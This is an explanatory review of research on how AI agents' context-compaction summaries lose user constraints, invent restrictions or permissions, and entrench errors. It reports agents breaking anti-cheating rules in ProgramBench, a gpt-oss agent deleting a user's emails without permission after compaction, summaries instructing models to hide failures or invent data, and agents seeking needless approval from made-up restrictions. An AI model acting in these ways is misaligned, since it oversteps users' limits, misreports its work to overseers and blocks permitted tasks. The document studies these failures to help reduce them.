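A user's rules often exist only in the conversation, so an agent can't recover them from its files. Salle and colleagues studied this with four models from 2026: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. They used three benchmarks with tasks that take hours. In PaperBench, an agent replicates machine-learning papers. In ProgramBench, it rebuilds an existing program without the source code, and in PostTrainBench, it improves a small language model by training it further. In the standard condition, each model summarised its own work. Gemini rarely filled enough of its context to need compaction, so its runs provide little evidence.

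The first message in ProgramBench contains three rules against cheating. The agent must not copy the original program, must not use the internet, and must write an original implementation. Claude Sonnet 5 read each summary separately and judged which rules it still contained. A researcher labelled 110 of the summaries without seeing Sonnet's verdicts, and the two sets of labels mostly matched. In most of the disagreements, Sonnet had counted a missing rule as kept, so the summaries may have dropped rules slightly more often than Sonnet counted.

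| Model | Summaries missing all three rules | Summaries missing at least one | Average number missing (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 43% | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 25% | 90% | 1.76 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 80% | 99% | 2.73 |

The models lost these rules even though the prompt asked them to keep constraints. On average, 0.92 rules were missing after the first compaction, 1.93 by the tenth and 2.65 by the thirtieth. Each new summary draws on the previous one, so a missing rule is unlikely to come back. Part of the increase may also come from the mix of models. GPT-5.3-Codex lost the most rules and compacted most often, so it has more weight in the later averages.

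Benchmark scores hardly reflect these losses. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether compaction came at 160,000 or 380,000 tokens, so frequent compaction would look harmless for these two models from scores alone.

The researchers also examined 44 real coding sessions from the SWE-chat collection, in which people gave the agent instructions as it worked. Claude Sonnet 5 extracted 269 constraints that still applied when compaction began, then checked whether the next summary contained them. The summaries dropped 19% of them, or 24.5% according to a second judge, GPT-5.6 Sol. They dropped 6.2% of feature requests, such as a new button or warning, but 35.9% of instructions about how to work, such as pausing for review between phases, and 36.8% of limits on what the agent could change.

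Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, but may drop rules, which it needs only to continue the task correctly. An agent can hardly proceed without a feature request, which describes the next piece of work, but it can proceed without an instruction to leave a file alone, which adds no work. The explanation fits both sets of results, but the researchers did not test it directly.

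### Why another test found heavier losses

Summaries of the coding sessions kept 81% of the users' constraints, but *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that only about 17% of side constraints survived on average. Side constraints are instructions that limit how the agent does a task without changing its goal, such as showing the user every email draft before sending it.

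Wang and colleagues wrote 15 such constraints. In the main test, they inserted one at a time into the first user message of a record of about 100,000 tokens. They built the records from chats, tool-using agent sessions and web research. To reach that length, they joined an average of 128 separate conversations for each chat record and about seven sessions for each agent record. Most of the text after a constraint therefore had little to do with it, unlike in a real coding session, where the user's constraints usually concern the same project as the rest of the conversation.

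Most of the summarisers were also smaller open-weight models, such as gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-30B. GPT-5.4-mini, which received records of 220,000 tokens, kept between 6.7% and 98% of the constraints, depending on the setting. The chat records were the hardest for all the models.

Artificial records explain only part of the difference. Wang and colleagues found 126 constraints that people had written in real bug reports, each with an unaltered record of a coding agent working on the bug. No method kept more than 28.6% of them. In another check, gpt-oss-120b summarised its own research records and kept 8.4%, so having done the work did not prevent the loss. Weaker summarisers probably account for much of the remaining gap.

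Users can make constraints a little more likely to survive. Constraints were kept more often when they came late in the record, when the user repeated them or when the wording marked them as important. For gpt-oss-120b with one of its two prompts, saying that a constraint was important and applied for the rest of the session raised retention from 9.1% to 24.1% in the agent records. Shorter records helped much more. In the best case, retention reached about 90% at 10,000 tokens, but compacting at 10,000 tokens would mean compacting far more often.

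The most effective remedy was to have a separate small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read only the user's messages, list any constraints it found and attach the list to the summary. This preserved 90.3% to 95.1% of the constraints. On questions testing whether it would follow them, the working model chose the compliant option at least 93% of the time, compared with about 54% when it had only the summary.

### Whether agents break the rules they lose

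An agent may never need a rule that its summary dropped, may behave well without it, or may have broken it before the summary existed. Salle and colleagues write that cheating in ProgramBench began before the first compaction, but their detailed counts support this only for Claude Opus 4.6. Cheating began that early in 10 of the 12 Claude Opus 4.6 runs with violations, compared with 1 of 11 for GPT-5.4 and none of 10 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

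That doesn't show that compaction caused the GPT models' violations, because their summaries dropped most rules at nearly every compaction. A fairer comparison is to check each rule between one compaction and the next, excluding runs in which the agent had cheated before the first compaction. Agents broke 0.6% of the rules their latest summary had dropped and 0.3% of those it had kept. In the coding sessions, agents violated 7 of the 24 dropped constraints that became relevant again (29%) and 26 of the 137 preserved ones (19%). Agents broke dropped rules more often in both cases, as expected, but either difference could be due to chance.

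Wang and colleagues found a much clearer effect in an experiment modelled on a real incident in which an agent deleted a user's emails. They asked a gpt-oss-120b agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it "don't act until I tell you to". The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction, when the user sent a short message such as "continue", it deleted emails without permission in 30 of them.

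The summary kept the instruction in 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%). When the user repeated the instruction after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. Some summaries had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to carrying them out, and repeating the instruction did not correct that error.

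The difference between the two studies is understandable. In the inbox, the forbidden action was the obvious next step, so losing the instruction mattered immediately. But a coding agent that has lost the rule against internet access may have no reason to go online for hours.

### Rules and permissions nobody gave

A summary can also contain instructions with no basis in the record. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) checked summaries written by two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, for false statements about what an agent may do. The agents did simulated office and coding tasks, and a hidden list recorded which actions needed approval. After compaction, the same model continued from its summary, which was labelled as "written by you before a context reset", without seeing the user's original request.

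Some of the false statements were restrictions, and others were permissions. In one task, the agent could publish release notes without approval, but the system refused its request to publish them to the wrong place. In its summary, the agent misreported this refusal as a requirement to get approval from the document's owner. In another task, a colleague approved renaming a folder and then withdrew the approval, but the summary included only the approval.

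On new examples of the test tasks, unsupported restrictions appeared in 1.2% of Qwen3-8B's summaries and 2.4% of gpt-oss-20b's, and unsupported permissions in 0.1% and 1.3%. These figures are probably too low, because two copies of Claude Opus 5.5 checked only the summaries that a simple program had flagged, and when Chu read a sample of 60 items, he found more unsupported statements than the two copies had.

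Chu tested whether the false sentences affected the agent's behaviour by restoring each task to the moment of compaction and running the rest of it several times. Some runs used the original summary, and others used a version with neutral filler in place of the false sentences. If a false restriction was making the agent ask for unnecessary approval, it should have asked less often in the runs with filler.

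The evidence on restrictions was weak. In the test planned in advance, the agent asked for confirmation in 126 of 148 runs with the original summary and 119 of 148 with the filler, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.58). In a follow-up, the number fell from 121 to 106 of 156 runs (p = 0.027), but the drop was no longer significant when Chu left out either of two groups of runs from a single task type.

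One reason may be that most of these restrictions followed a refused request for the wrong target. Deleting the false sentence didn't tell the agent the right target, so it often asked again. When Chu replaced the sentence with the true permission, including the allowed target, confirmation requests fell to 43 of 148 runs in the first test and 27 of 156 in the second.

The effect was stronger for false permissions. Replacing them reduced the number of runs with unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 of 120, while replacing unrelated sentences left it at 25. Agents with the full history took no unauthorised actions. But Chu decided to combine these runs only after seeing the first results, and the whole improvement came from gpt-oss-20b on four types of task. A later set showed a smaller drop, from 17 to 11 of 48 runs, which was not significant.

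In 46 of 64 cases of invented restrictions from the tasks Chu used for development, the agent had already speculated in its reasoning that the action might need approval. The summary then presented this guess as a requirement. The vague sentence "Some actions need approval" in the system prompt may have encouraged such guesses.

Chu replaced that sentence with one that required approval only in cases named in the rules or the user's request. The share of summaries with unsupported restrictions fell from 5.0% to 1.8% in the development tasks and from 1.8% to 0.3% in the test tasks. The agents asked for necessary approvals about as often as before. This is an easy improvement if the written rules cover every necessary approval. If they don't, the new sentence could discourage an agent from asking when it should.

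Larger models invent instructions as well. Chu describes two reports in which OpenAI examined summaries its models wrote during reinforcement learning. In one case, a model followed restrictions it had made up before compaction. Other summaries contained instructions to hide failures or invent missing data. OpenAI flagged such instructions in 2.15% of one model's summaries and 0.27% of another's.

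## What happens when a model rewrites its own summary many times

When an agent compacts its context many times during a long task, a missing rule or an invented restriction in one summary can carry over into the next, so small losses and errors can add up. How much they add up depends partly on whether the agent can still access the original record.

### What a chain of summaries can't recover

Suppose an agent writes a summary s1 from its record, then writes s2 from s1 alone, s3 from s2 alone, and so on. Let Y be a fact from the record, such as the port number of a server. The mutual information I(Y; s) is the number of bits by which reading s reduces the uncertainty about Y. The data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, then gives:

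```
I(Y; s1) ≥ I(Y; s2) ≥ I(Y; s3) ≥ ...
```

A summary written only from the previous one can't contain more information about the record than the previous one did. If the first summary has "a non-standard port" where the record had 8443, the model can only guess the number when it writes the second. A later summary can still be more useful than an earlier one, for example if it moves a buried fact to the top, where the agent is more likely to act on it.

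Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, use the same theorem to derive a minimum error rate for any compressed memory. For a fact with N equally likely values and a memory of B bits, it comes to:

```
P(wrong answer) ≥ (log2 N − B − 1) / log2 N
```

If there are 1,024 possible values and the summary has room for only 4 bits, the agent must be wrong at least (10 − 4 − 1)/10 = 50% of the time. A 1,000-token summary has room for thousands of bits, so any single fact fits easily. The limit starts to matter when the agent could need any of several thousand details in later steps.

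### A detail kept nine times out of ten

Suppose each compaction keeps a particular detail with probability 0.9, whatever happened before. The detail then survives n compactions with probability 0.9^n, which is 59% after five, 35% after ten and 12% after twenty. A summariser that looks reliable in a single test can therefore lose most details over a long task.

Details are rarely lost at a constant rate. Some are more prominent than others, and those that survive one compaction are likely to survive the next. If half of the details always survive and the other half survive with probability 0.8, the average survival rate for one compaction is still 0.9, but 55% of the details remain after ten. Losses can also speed up as more work has to fit into the same space. In a test reported in *Facts as First-Class Objects* (Zahn and Chana, 2026), 91% of a user's project constraints survived one compaction,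 62% survived two and 46% survived three. A constant survival rate of 91% would have left 75% after three.

The agent may also recover a lost detail, for example by reopening the configuration file that contains the port number. In that case the inequality doesn't apply, because the next summary draws on more than the previous summary.

In the simple case, the total loss grows more slowly over time. The first ten compactions remove 65% of the details, but the next ten remove only another 23%, because less is left to lose. Colaco and Lahjouji instead predict that when agents overwrite their memory with summaries, errors grow faster than the number of compactions. They explain this by saying that each summary discards facts the next one can no longer use, but that alone would produce only the slowing pattern. Errors could grow faster if one missing fact led to further mistakes, or if later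 compactions had to compress harder.

A test of the prediction used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, which read a long document in pieces and then had to recall twelve facts from it. In one version, the model periodically replaced its memory with a new summary. In the other, the scaffold kept every piece in an archive and fetched the relevant one for each question. Recall was about 95% with the archive, however often compaction took place. With summaries it was between 33% and 56%, and it was lowest when compaction was most frequent. The summaries lost a lot of information at every frequency, but the results don't clearly show that the loss accelerates. The archive's advantage is unsurprising because it still contained the whole document.

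### Rewriting without having to shorten

A summary loses details partly because it has to be short. Experiments in which a model repeatedly translates or rephrases a text have no such length limit, so any changes come from the rewriting itself.

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models translate short English documents into another language and back 100 times. They used 150 documents each from collections of news, book summaries and film scripts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked the facts in the resulting versions against the original. In the first experiment, each chain of translations used one model, either Llama-3.1-8B or Mistral-7B.

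One news article was about a fine for a lorry driver whose load of slabs had destroyed a passing car worth £50,000. After Llama had translated the article into Thai and back ten times, it described a bus that had received a $50,000 fine. After fifty round trips, the bus had received $50,000 in compensation, and after a hundred, a small car had received the compensation. The figure of 50,000 remained throughout, but it changed from the value of a car to a fine and then to a payment. A calculation that counts each detail as either kept or lost would miss this kind of damage.

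The other language made a large difference to how fast factuality fell. For news articles translated by Llama, the factuality score had an average slope of −0.004 with French and −0.018 with Thai. Mistral's slopes were steeper, at −0.007 and −0.038. These slopes are useful for comparing languages and models, but they can't be the average loss per round over the whole chain, because a score between 0 and 1 can fall by at most 0.01 per round on average over 100 rounds, and both Thai slopes are steeper than that.

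A second experiment used Llama or Mistral, chosen at random, for each translation. The mixed chain's slope was −0.007 with French and −0.035 with Thai, about as bad as Mistral alone, so adding a second model of similar size gave no protection. Chains with more languages lost facts very quickly. When each round passed through four other languages, with the two models mixed, the factuality score was 0.054 after ten rounds and 0.04 after a hundred, so almost all of the loss happened in the first ten rounds.

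Rephrasing in English also distorted the text, although the models were prompted to keep its full meaning. On 30 news articles, Llama alone lost facts most slowly, and a mixture of Llama, Mistral and Gemma-2-9B lost them fastest.

Lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token, slowed the distortion. At a temperature close to zero, Llama's factuality score fell slightly in the first two rounds and then stayed level, while at 1.0 it kept falling. A stricter prompt that told the model not to add, omit or modify any detail also slowed the distortion. Mohamed and colleagues tested both changes on only 30 articles, and they tested temperature only with French, the language that had caused the least distortion. All the translating models had between seven and nine billion parameters, so current models may do considerably better.

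### Where repeated rewriting settles

The low-temperature chain stopped changing once the text reached a form that the model reproduced almost exactly. This final text isn't necessarily accurate, because later rounds also preserve any error from the first two.

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) had already studied how texts settle in this way in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*. They tested six models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama3-70B. Each main chain used a single model for 50 steps. The tasks were to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. For each model and task, they ran five chains from each of 20 starting texts and measured toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length.

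To find out where a chain was heading, they fitted a straight line that predicts a property of the final text from the same property of the first:

```
final     = I + s × initial
attractor = I / (1 − s)
strength  = 1 − s
```

The attractor is the value that the chain would approach if it continued indefinitely, and the strength is the share of the distance to the attractor that 50 steps cover. Suppose the line for length is final = 700 + 0.3 × initial. A text of 2,000 characters would shrink to 1,300 after 50 steps and to 1,090 after another 50, while a text of 200 characters would grow to 760 after 50 steps. Both lengths approach an attractor of 700 / (1 − 0.3) = 1,000 characters, with a strength of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7.

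Every combination had such an attractor. The pull was strongest for toxicity, which quickly fell almost to zero. The pull on length was weaker, and texts became shorter on average with GPT-3.5 and Llama3-8B but longer with GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral. Of the three tasks, rephrasing had the weakest pull and continuing the text had the strongest, so the drift was smaller when the instructions left less freedom. The results after one step often did not predict those after many. Perez and colleagues measured only general properties of the text, not whether its facts were still correct.

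Wording can also settle into a cycle. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences 15 times in a row. One sentence described the filibuster as a way to stop 51 senators from "steamrolling the opposition". After several rounds, GPT-4o-mini was alternating between two versions without returning to "steamrolling". One version used "a safeguard to prevent" and "dominating", and the other used "a protection to stop" and "overpowering".

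The researchers measured this with a score that compares each text T_i with the one from two rounds before:

```
τ = 1 − average of d(T_i, T_(i−2))
```

Here d is the edit distance between the two texts, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A τ of 1 means every text is identical to the one two rounds earlier. Values of τ ranged from 0.60 for Llama3-70B to 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-4o at 0.81. For comparison, a direct paraphrase had an edit distance of 0.68 from its source, which corresponds to a τ of 0.32.

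These chains used one model each, but the cycle persisted when Wang and colleagues alternated between four models or between four prompts. Raising the temperature increased the differences between rounds, but the cycle continued until the text became nonsense. When the model also had the previous paraphrase in its context and had to avoid repeating it, the cycle grew from two steps to three.

An agent's summaries are unlikely to cycle like this. The cycles appeared in tasks a model can reverse, such as paraphrasing and translating, but a model can't restore a detail its summary has dropped. An agent also adds new work to its summary each time. The drift towards a model's usual way of writing probably affects an agent's summaries too, and it would do the most harm where unusual wording matters, such as in a user's carefully limited permission.

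### How a wrong conclusion becomes fixed

A summary can keep a wrong conclusion and drop the evidence against it. In *Reclaim Evaluation*, Kwon (2026), an independent researcher working alone, tested what happens then, using arithmetic and logic problems with known answers.

In one problem, a shopper buys 7 notebooks at $4 each and 9 pens at $2 each, for a total of $46. A planted remark gives the pens subtotal as $27 instead of $18, so the model gets a total of $55. A new session then starts with only a short note from the old one. The user says the pens subtotal is wrong and needs rechecking, but doesn't give the correct figure.

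If the note contains the items and prices, the model can add them up again. With such a note, Llama-3.1-8B gave the right total in 99% of runs and Grok 4.3 in all of them. When the note contained only the wrong total, neither model ever gave the right one. The difference was due to the note's content and not its length, because recovery stayed at zero when Kwon padded the wrong-total note with neutral filler until it was at least as long as the note with the prices.

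As Kwon acknowledges, part of this result is true by definition, because nobody can recompute a total without the prices. But the models differed in what they did instead. With an empty note, Llama and Grok declined to answer every time. With the wrong total in the note, Llama gave a wrong answer in 17% of runs and Grok in 57%, usually the old $55 or its equivalent. DeepSeek and Qwen2.5-7B also gave wrong answers much more often than with an empty note, so four of the eight models tested did worse with the wrong total than with no information. The other four, all from OpenAI or Anthropic, declined in both cases.

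Those four models were safe only when they could decline to answer. Agents often pass values to tools through forms with required fields, so Kwon repeated the test with an answer field that required a number. The table gives percentages of 96 runs in which the note contained only the wrong total.

| Model | Any wrong answer, free to decline | The old wrong total, number required |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17 | 49 |
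| Grok 4.3 | 57 | 100 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 81 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 85 |

When the note was empty and the models had to give a number, they sometimes made one up, but it never matched the old total. Both figures are wrong, but the error in the old total may be harder to notice because that total agrees with everything else the agent has written.

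The gap between the two kinds of note also appeared in simulated customer service tasks from τ-bench. Eight models chose the correct action in 76% of cases when the note contained the customer's requirements, and in 6% when it contained only the earlier wrong decision. But some of the smaller models also acted wrongly with an empty note, so a note containing the wrong decision was not always worse than an empty one.

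As a remedy, Kwon prompts the summariser to keep the material needed to work out an answer but leave out the answer itself. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote the notes, models reading them recovered the correct answer in 49% to 88% of cases, depending on the task and the reader. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 both wrote the notes and answered, it recovered the answers to all 32 arithmetic problems. But it also recovered 91% of them from an ordinary running summary, so a strong summariser may gain little from the special prompt. On logic problems, the prompt did no better than an ordinary summary, even when a weaker model wrote the notes.

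The remedy also fails when the source is too long to fit in the note. Kwon lengthened the shopping lists but kept the note the same size. Recovery was 88% when every item fitted and zero as soon as one did not. Kwon also reports that in a chain of notes, a single wrong conclusion without its source affected more and more later steps, and only supplying the right answer could repair them.

### Errors that survive contrary evidence

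Having the evidence available may not be enough if the model trusts its old notes more. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *KEEPER*, describe this as self-consistency bias, in which a false claim already in an agent's memory persists as the agent rewrites that memory. Their agent, built on Llama-3.2-3B, updates its memory after every action from four inputs:

```
new memory = M(subtask, old memory, last action, new observation)
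```

In one run of a simulated science task, the agent's memory recorded that it was in a bathroom with a metal pot containing an unknown substance. The agent then observed that it was in a kitchen with an empty pot. It corrected the room in its memory but left the unknown substance in the pot. Over the following updates, it kept recording the substance despite repeatedly observing an empty pot, and it got the room wrong again. The claim about the pot eventually became vague and then disappeared, but the agent never corrected it.

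This agent kept receiving the evidence, which was no longer available in Kwon's test. The failure resembles contextual drag, where models followed a draft they had recognised as wrong. But it comes from a single run that the researchers selected afterwards, so it shows only that such errors can happen, not that they are common.

Choi and colleagues also tested several additions to the agent's training. The most successful trained the agent to predict a reward from its internal state while writing the memory. On household tasks in new settings, this raised the success rate from 92.5% to 95.5%, a difference of four tasks out of 134. Making the agent less sensitive to changes in the old memory raised it to 94.8%, while training the agent to match the meaning of a reference memory lowered it to 90.3%. The researchers did not measure whether false claims became less persistent. The same parameters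 write the memory and choose the agent's actions, so the gains may have come from better actions instead of better memory.

### Errors that return in new notes

Some agents keep notes from one task to the next, usually as general rules drawn from earlier attempts. An error can return after the faulty rule behind it is deleted. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a cycle in which the agent acts on a rule, the scaffold records those actions, and the model later derives a similar rule from the record.

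Their alternative keeps only records of past attempts and their outcomes. For each new task, the agent retrieves a few relevant records and either uses them directly or writes temporary guidance from them, which the scaffold discards afterwards. The researchers tested this with three open-weight models on household tasks, online shopping and science experiments. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 training attempts and tried a separate set of tasks after each round.

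After the last round, the agents with temporary guidance succeeded on 59.9% of these tasks on average. Agents that stored only records succeeded on 53.5%, those that stored only rules on 49.0%, and those that stored both on 49.3%. The agents with temporary guidance also made the fewest model calls on average. An agent can therefore work from the original records without excessive computation if it retrieves only a few of them.

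That comparison changes more than one variable, because the new agent also learned which kind of guidance to write. In a more controlled test, agents wrote guidance in both conditions, and the only difference was whether the scaffold kept it for later tasks.

| Model and task | Guidance discarded (% success) | Guidance stored (% success) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, household | 54.7 | 26.7 |
| Llama-4-Scout, shopping | 46.3 | 34.0 |
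| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household | 96.0 | 92.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 54.0 | 47.3 |

Discarding the guidance helped every time, and by far the most for the weaker model on household tasks. This supports using temporary guidance, but it doesn't show that the difference was caused by errors reappearing in new rules. To look for this effect, Wang and colleagues flagged a rule as harmful if agents that retrieved it had a success rate at least five percentage points lower than agents that didn't. For each new rule, they then traced which earlier rules had been in the context during the attempts it was based on.

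In most of the six settings the researchers examined, rules descended from a flagged rule were more likely to be flagged themselves. The largest gap was 55 percentage points, for Llama-4-Scout on household tasks. The researchers caution that this is only an association. Agents may retrieve certain rules mainly on difficult tasks, which would make both the old rule and its descendants look harmful. The data also don't include the group sizes needed to judge how reliable the gaps are.

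Two smaller tests suggest that faulty rules aren't the whole explanation. On 30 tasks involving everyday apps, Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded 23% of the time without rules, 40% with correct rules and 20% with deliberately wrong ones, so the wrong rules did little immediate harm. On shopping tasks, the agent with temporary guidance succeeded 56% of the time, but this fell to 44% when it also received a fixed set of stored rules that GPT-5.5 had already screened. Some of the harm may therefore come from applying reasonable rules to tasks they don't fit.

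## What happens when a different model writes the summary

In most of the experiments so far, the working model wrote the summaries it later used. Developers can have a separate model write them instead, usually to save money. The cleanest way to measure the effect is to change only the summariser. Only a few experiments do this with untrained summarisers. The separate model's summaries were much worse in some, made no difference in others, and were better in one.

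### Changing only the summariser

Salle and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 write the summaries for three larger models on PaperBench, where agents replicate machine-learning papers. Each model worked on three papers, with two runs per paper, and the scaffold had the record summarised when it reached 160,000 tokens. With Haiku's summaries, Claude Opus 4.6 scored within the margin of error of its usual result, but GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex did worse. On ProgramBench, where agents rebuild an existing program, using Haiku's summaries had no significant effect on any model.

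*Beyond Token Savings* (Satish, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test with the open-weight model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The model attempted each of 25 tasks three times. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports. When the record reached 15,000 tokens, a summary written by Qwen or one of two other models replaced everything after the task description.

*CompactionRL* reports another comparison, made before any training. In it, GLM-4.7-Flash worked on 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks using either its own summaries or summaries from two Qwen models. The table gives scores out of 100 for all three experiments, except for Claude Opus 4.6.

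| Working model | With its own summaries | Separate summariser | With its summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 38 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 53.3 | Qwen3.5-9B | 37.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 53.3 | Gemma-4-12B | 28.0 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 50.5 | Qwen3.5-27B | 55.5 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 50.5 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 49.0 |

All of these samples are small. The two GPT results come from six runs per condition. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B solved 40 of 75 attempts with its own summaries, 28 with Qwen3.5-9B's and 21 with Gemma's. GLM gained five percentage points, or ten tasks out of 200, which could be chance. Its runs also contained only about one summary each.

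Qwen's large losses from using another model's summaries shrank considerably when the scaffold cleared older tool outputs before summarising. Qwen scored 68.0% with its own summaries, 62.7% with Qwen3.5-9B's and 66.7% with Gemma's. Clearing leaves less text to condense, which probably gives a weak summariser fewer chances to drop something important. A developer who wants a cheap summariser could therefore use a fixed rule to clear the bulky outputs first.

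In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) found no clear loss from using a much smaller summariser. Their agent answered questions about collections of 1,000 documents, totalling 6 to 11 million tokens. Summarising that much text with GPT-5 would have been very expensive, so GPT-5-nano wrote the summaries and GPT-5 gave the final answer. On 20 random questions, the results were comparable to those with GPT-5's own summaries.

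Twenty questions are too few to rule out a difference of 10 or 15 points. The task was also easier than summarising an agent's work, because the question was known from the start and its answer depended on only a few of the documents.

### Why another model's summary may be worse

The most obvious explanation is that the separate model is less capable. When Qwen3.5-9B replaced a model from its own family as the summariser, that model's score fell by 16 points. GLM did better with summaries from Qwen3.5-27B, which is probably more capable than GLM. However, Claude Opus 4.6 did not do measurably worse with summaries from Haiku, which is a much weaker model.

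Experiments on answering questions from documents also suggest that the summariser's ability matters a great deal. In *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (He, Narayan and colleagues, 2025), one model condensed a document for a given question and another answered from the summary. The experiments varied the two models separately, mostly using open-weight families from 2024 and 2025. On a set of patient histories, replacing a Qwen2.5 summariser of about one billion parameters with one of seven billion raised accuracy by 60%. Increasing the answering model from 70 to 405 billion parameters raised it by at most 12%.

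That comparison favours the summariser, because the readers were already far larger and had less room to improve. Still, a large reader can't make up for a bad summary. He and colleagues found that 36.3% of the faulty summaries contained a wrong answer, 33.3% contained no answer and 30.4% left out necessary details. Across all their tests, the summariser's model family mattered most, followed by the summariser's size and then the reader's size.

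A summariser might also work better for a model from its own family. Haiku's summaries worked for another Claude model but failed for two OpenAI models, and Salle and colleagues suggest that the shared developer may be the reason. The other experiments don't support this as a general rule. The best summariser for GLM came from a different developer, and Qwen3.5-9B did badly as the summariser for a model from its own family.

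The Claude and GPT results may also differ because some models relied on summaries more than others. When writing their own summaries, the GPT models compacted much more often than Claude Opus 4.6, and GPT-5.3-Codex compacted most often. Frequent compaction gives a poor summariser more chances to do harm, and the more often a model had compacted, the more it lost when Haiku wrote its summaries.

A separate summariser may also do worse because it lacks the working model's private reasoning. OpenAI's models return their reasoning in encrypted form, which another company's model can't read. To test the effect of losing this reasoning, Salle and colleagues had models write their own summaries with all but the last ten turns of their reasoning removed. GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.59 to 0.43, the same as with Haiku's summaries. The missing reasoning could therefore account for all of its loss with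 Haiku, although each average comes from only six runs and the match may be a coincidence. Missing reasoning is a poor explanation for GPT-5.3-Codex's results, because that model did no worse without its old reasoning but lost half its score with Haiku's summaries.

*AgentBaton* (2026), which tests handing a strong model's unfinished work to a cheaper model, offers a further hint. When the strong model was GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3, the cheaper model usually did better with the record of that work in its context than with the same record in a log file. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol were mixed. The paper suggests this is partly because Sol doesn't expose its full reasoning, so the record in the context contains less that the cheaper model can use.

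Finally, a model may make better use of text written in its own style. Judge models tend to favour text they find predictable, but none of these experiments measured whether agents also work better from summaries in a familiar style. A close match in style doesn't seem essential, since Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *SumOne* that one specially trained summariser worked with several agents.

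### An experiment that would isolate authorship

None of these comparisons can show whether a model benefits from a summary because it wrote it. A better design would take two equally able models, A and B, and have each one work from its own summaries and from the other's. Let S_AB be A's score when B summarises its record. The benefit of writing one's own summary is then:

```
self-advantage = ½ [(S_AA − S_AB) + (S_BB − S_BA)]
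```

Suppose A scores 60 with its own summaries and 52 with B's, while B scores 50 with its own and 54 with A's. The self-advantage is ½ [8 + (−4)] = 2 points. The other 6 of the 8 points A loses with B's summaries arise because A writes better summaries for either model. That difference in skill adds 6 to the first term and subtracts 6 from the second, so it cancels out. This cancellation can fail if the models differ in ability, because a weak model may be unable to use the details in a strong model's summary.

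A positive result would leave another ambiguity, because in ordinary self-summarisation the same model does the earlier work, writes the summary and continues from it. The model may benefit from knowing the work, from writing in a way that suits itself as the reader, or from both. To separate these benefits, one model has to start a task and another has to finish it.

*The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to such an experiment. Its coding agents switched models partway through tasks from SWE-bench Verified. At the switch, either the outgoing or the incoming model summarised the same record, and the incoming model continued from that summary. In other conditions, the incoming model received the full record or only the edited files. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over seven switching points.

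| Outgoing → incoming model | Outgoing model's summary | Incoming model's summary | Full record | Files only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 → Opus 4.7 | 71.8 | 69.6 | 69.2 | 72.4 |
| Opus 4.7 → Haiku 4.5 | 66.8 | 63.7 | 65.6 | 60.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna → Sol | 68.8 | 68.8 | 67.5 | 79.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol → Luna | 79.8 | 80.4 | 81.0 | 75.4 |

In the Claude pair, whichever model had done the work wrote the more useful summary, by 2.2 points in one direction and 3.1 in the other. This held even when that model was Haiku, so greater ability alone can't explain it. The GPT pair showed almost no difference. Together, the results suggest at most a small benefit from having done the work.

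This design can also hide a real effect. The summary's writer was always either the model that had done the work or the model that would read the summary. If both roles help, the comparison shows only the difference between the two benefits, and in the GPT pair they may have cancelled out. The two models in each pair also came from the same family and differed greatly in ability. An experiment with two equally strong models from different developers would be more informative.

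The quality of the earlier work mattered more than which model summarised it. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 79.7% of tasks when it received only Luna's edited files, about 11 points more than with either summary. This fits the evidence on contextual drag, since a weaker model's record contains more mistakes. When Luna continued Sol's work, it scored about 5 points lower without any account of what Sol had done.

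### Alternatives to a summary

Salle and colleagues also compared self-summarisation with methods that keep or remove different parts of the record. None beat it by more than the margin of error on any of the three benchmarks.

Saving the full record to a file should in principle prevent any loss, but on PaperBench the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed. Either the models seldom needed the missing details or they seldom looked for them. GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 0.38 to about 0.24, even though the file only adds information. It may have wasted effort reading the file, or the drop may be chance. If chance can move a score by 14 points, the losses of 16 and 20 points with Haiku's summaries are also less certain.

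Another method cleared older tool outputs before they could fill the context, and summarised only if the context still reached its limit. On PaperBench, it scored about the same as self-summarisation alone for every model.

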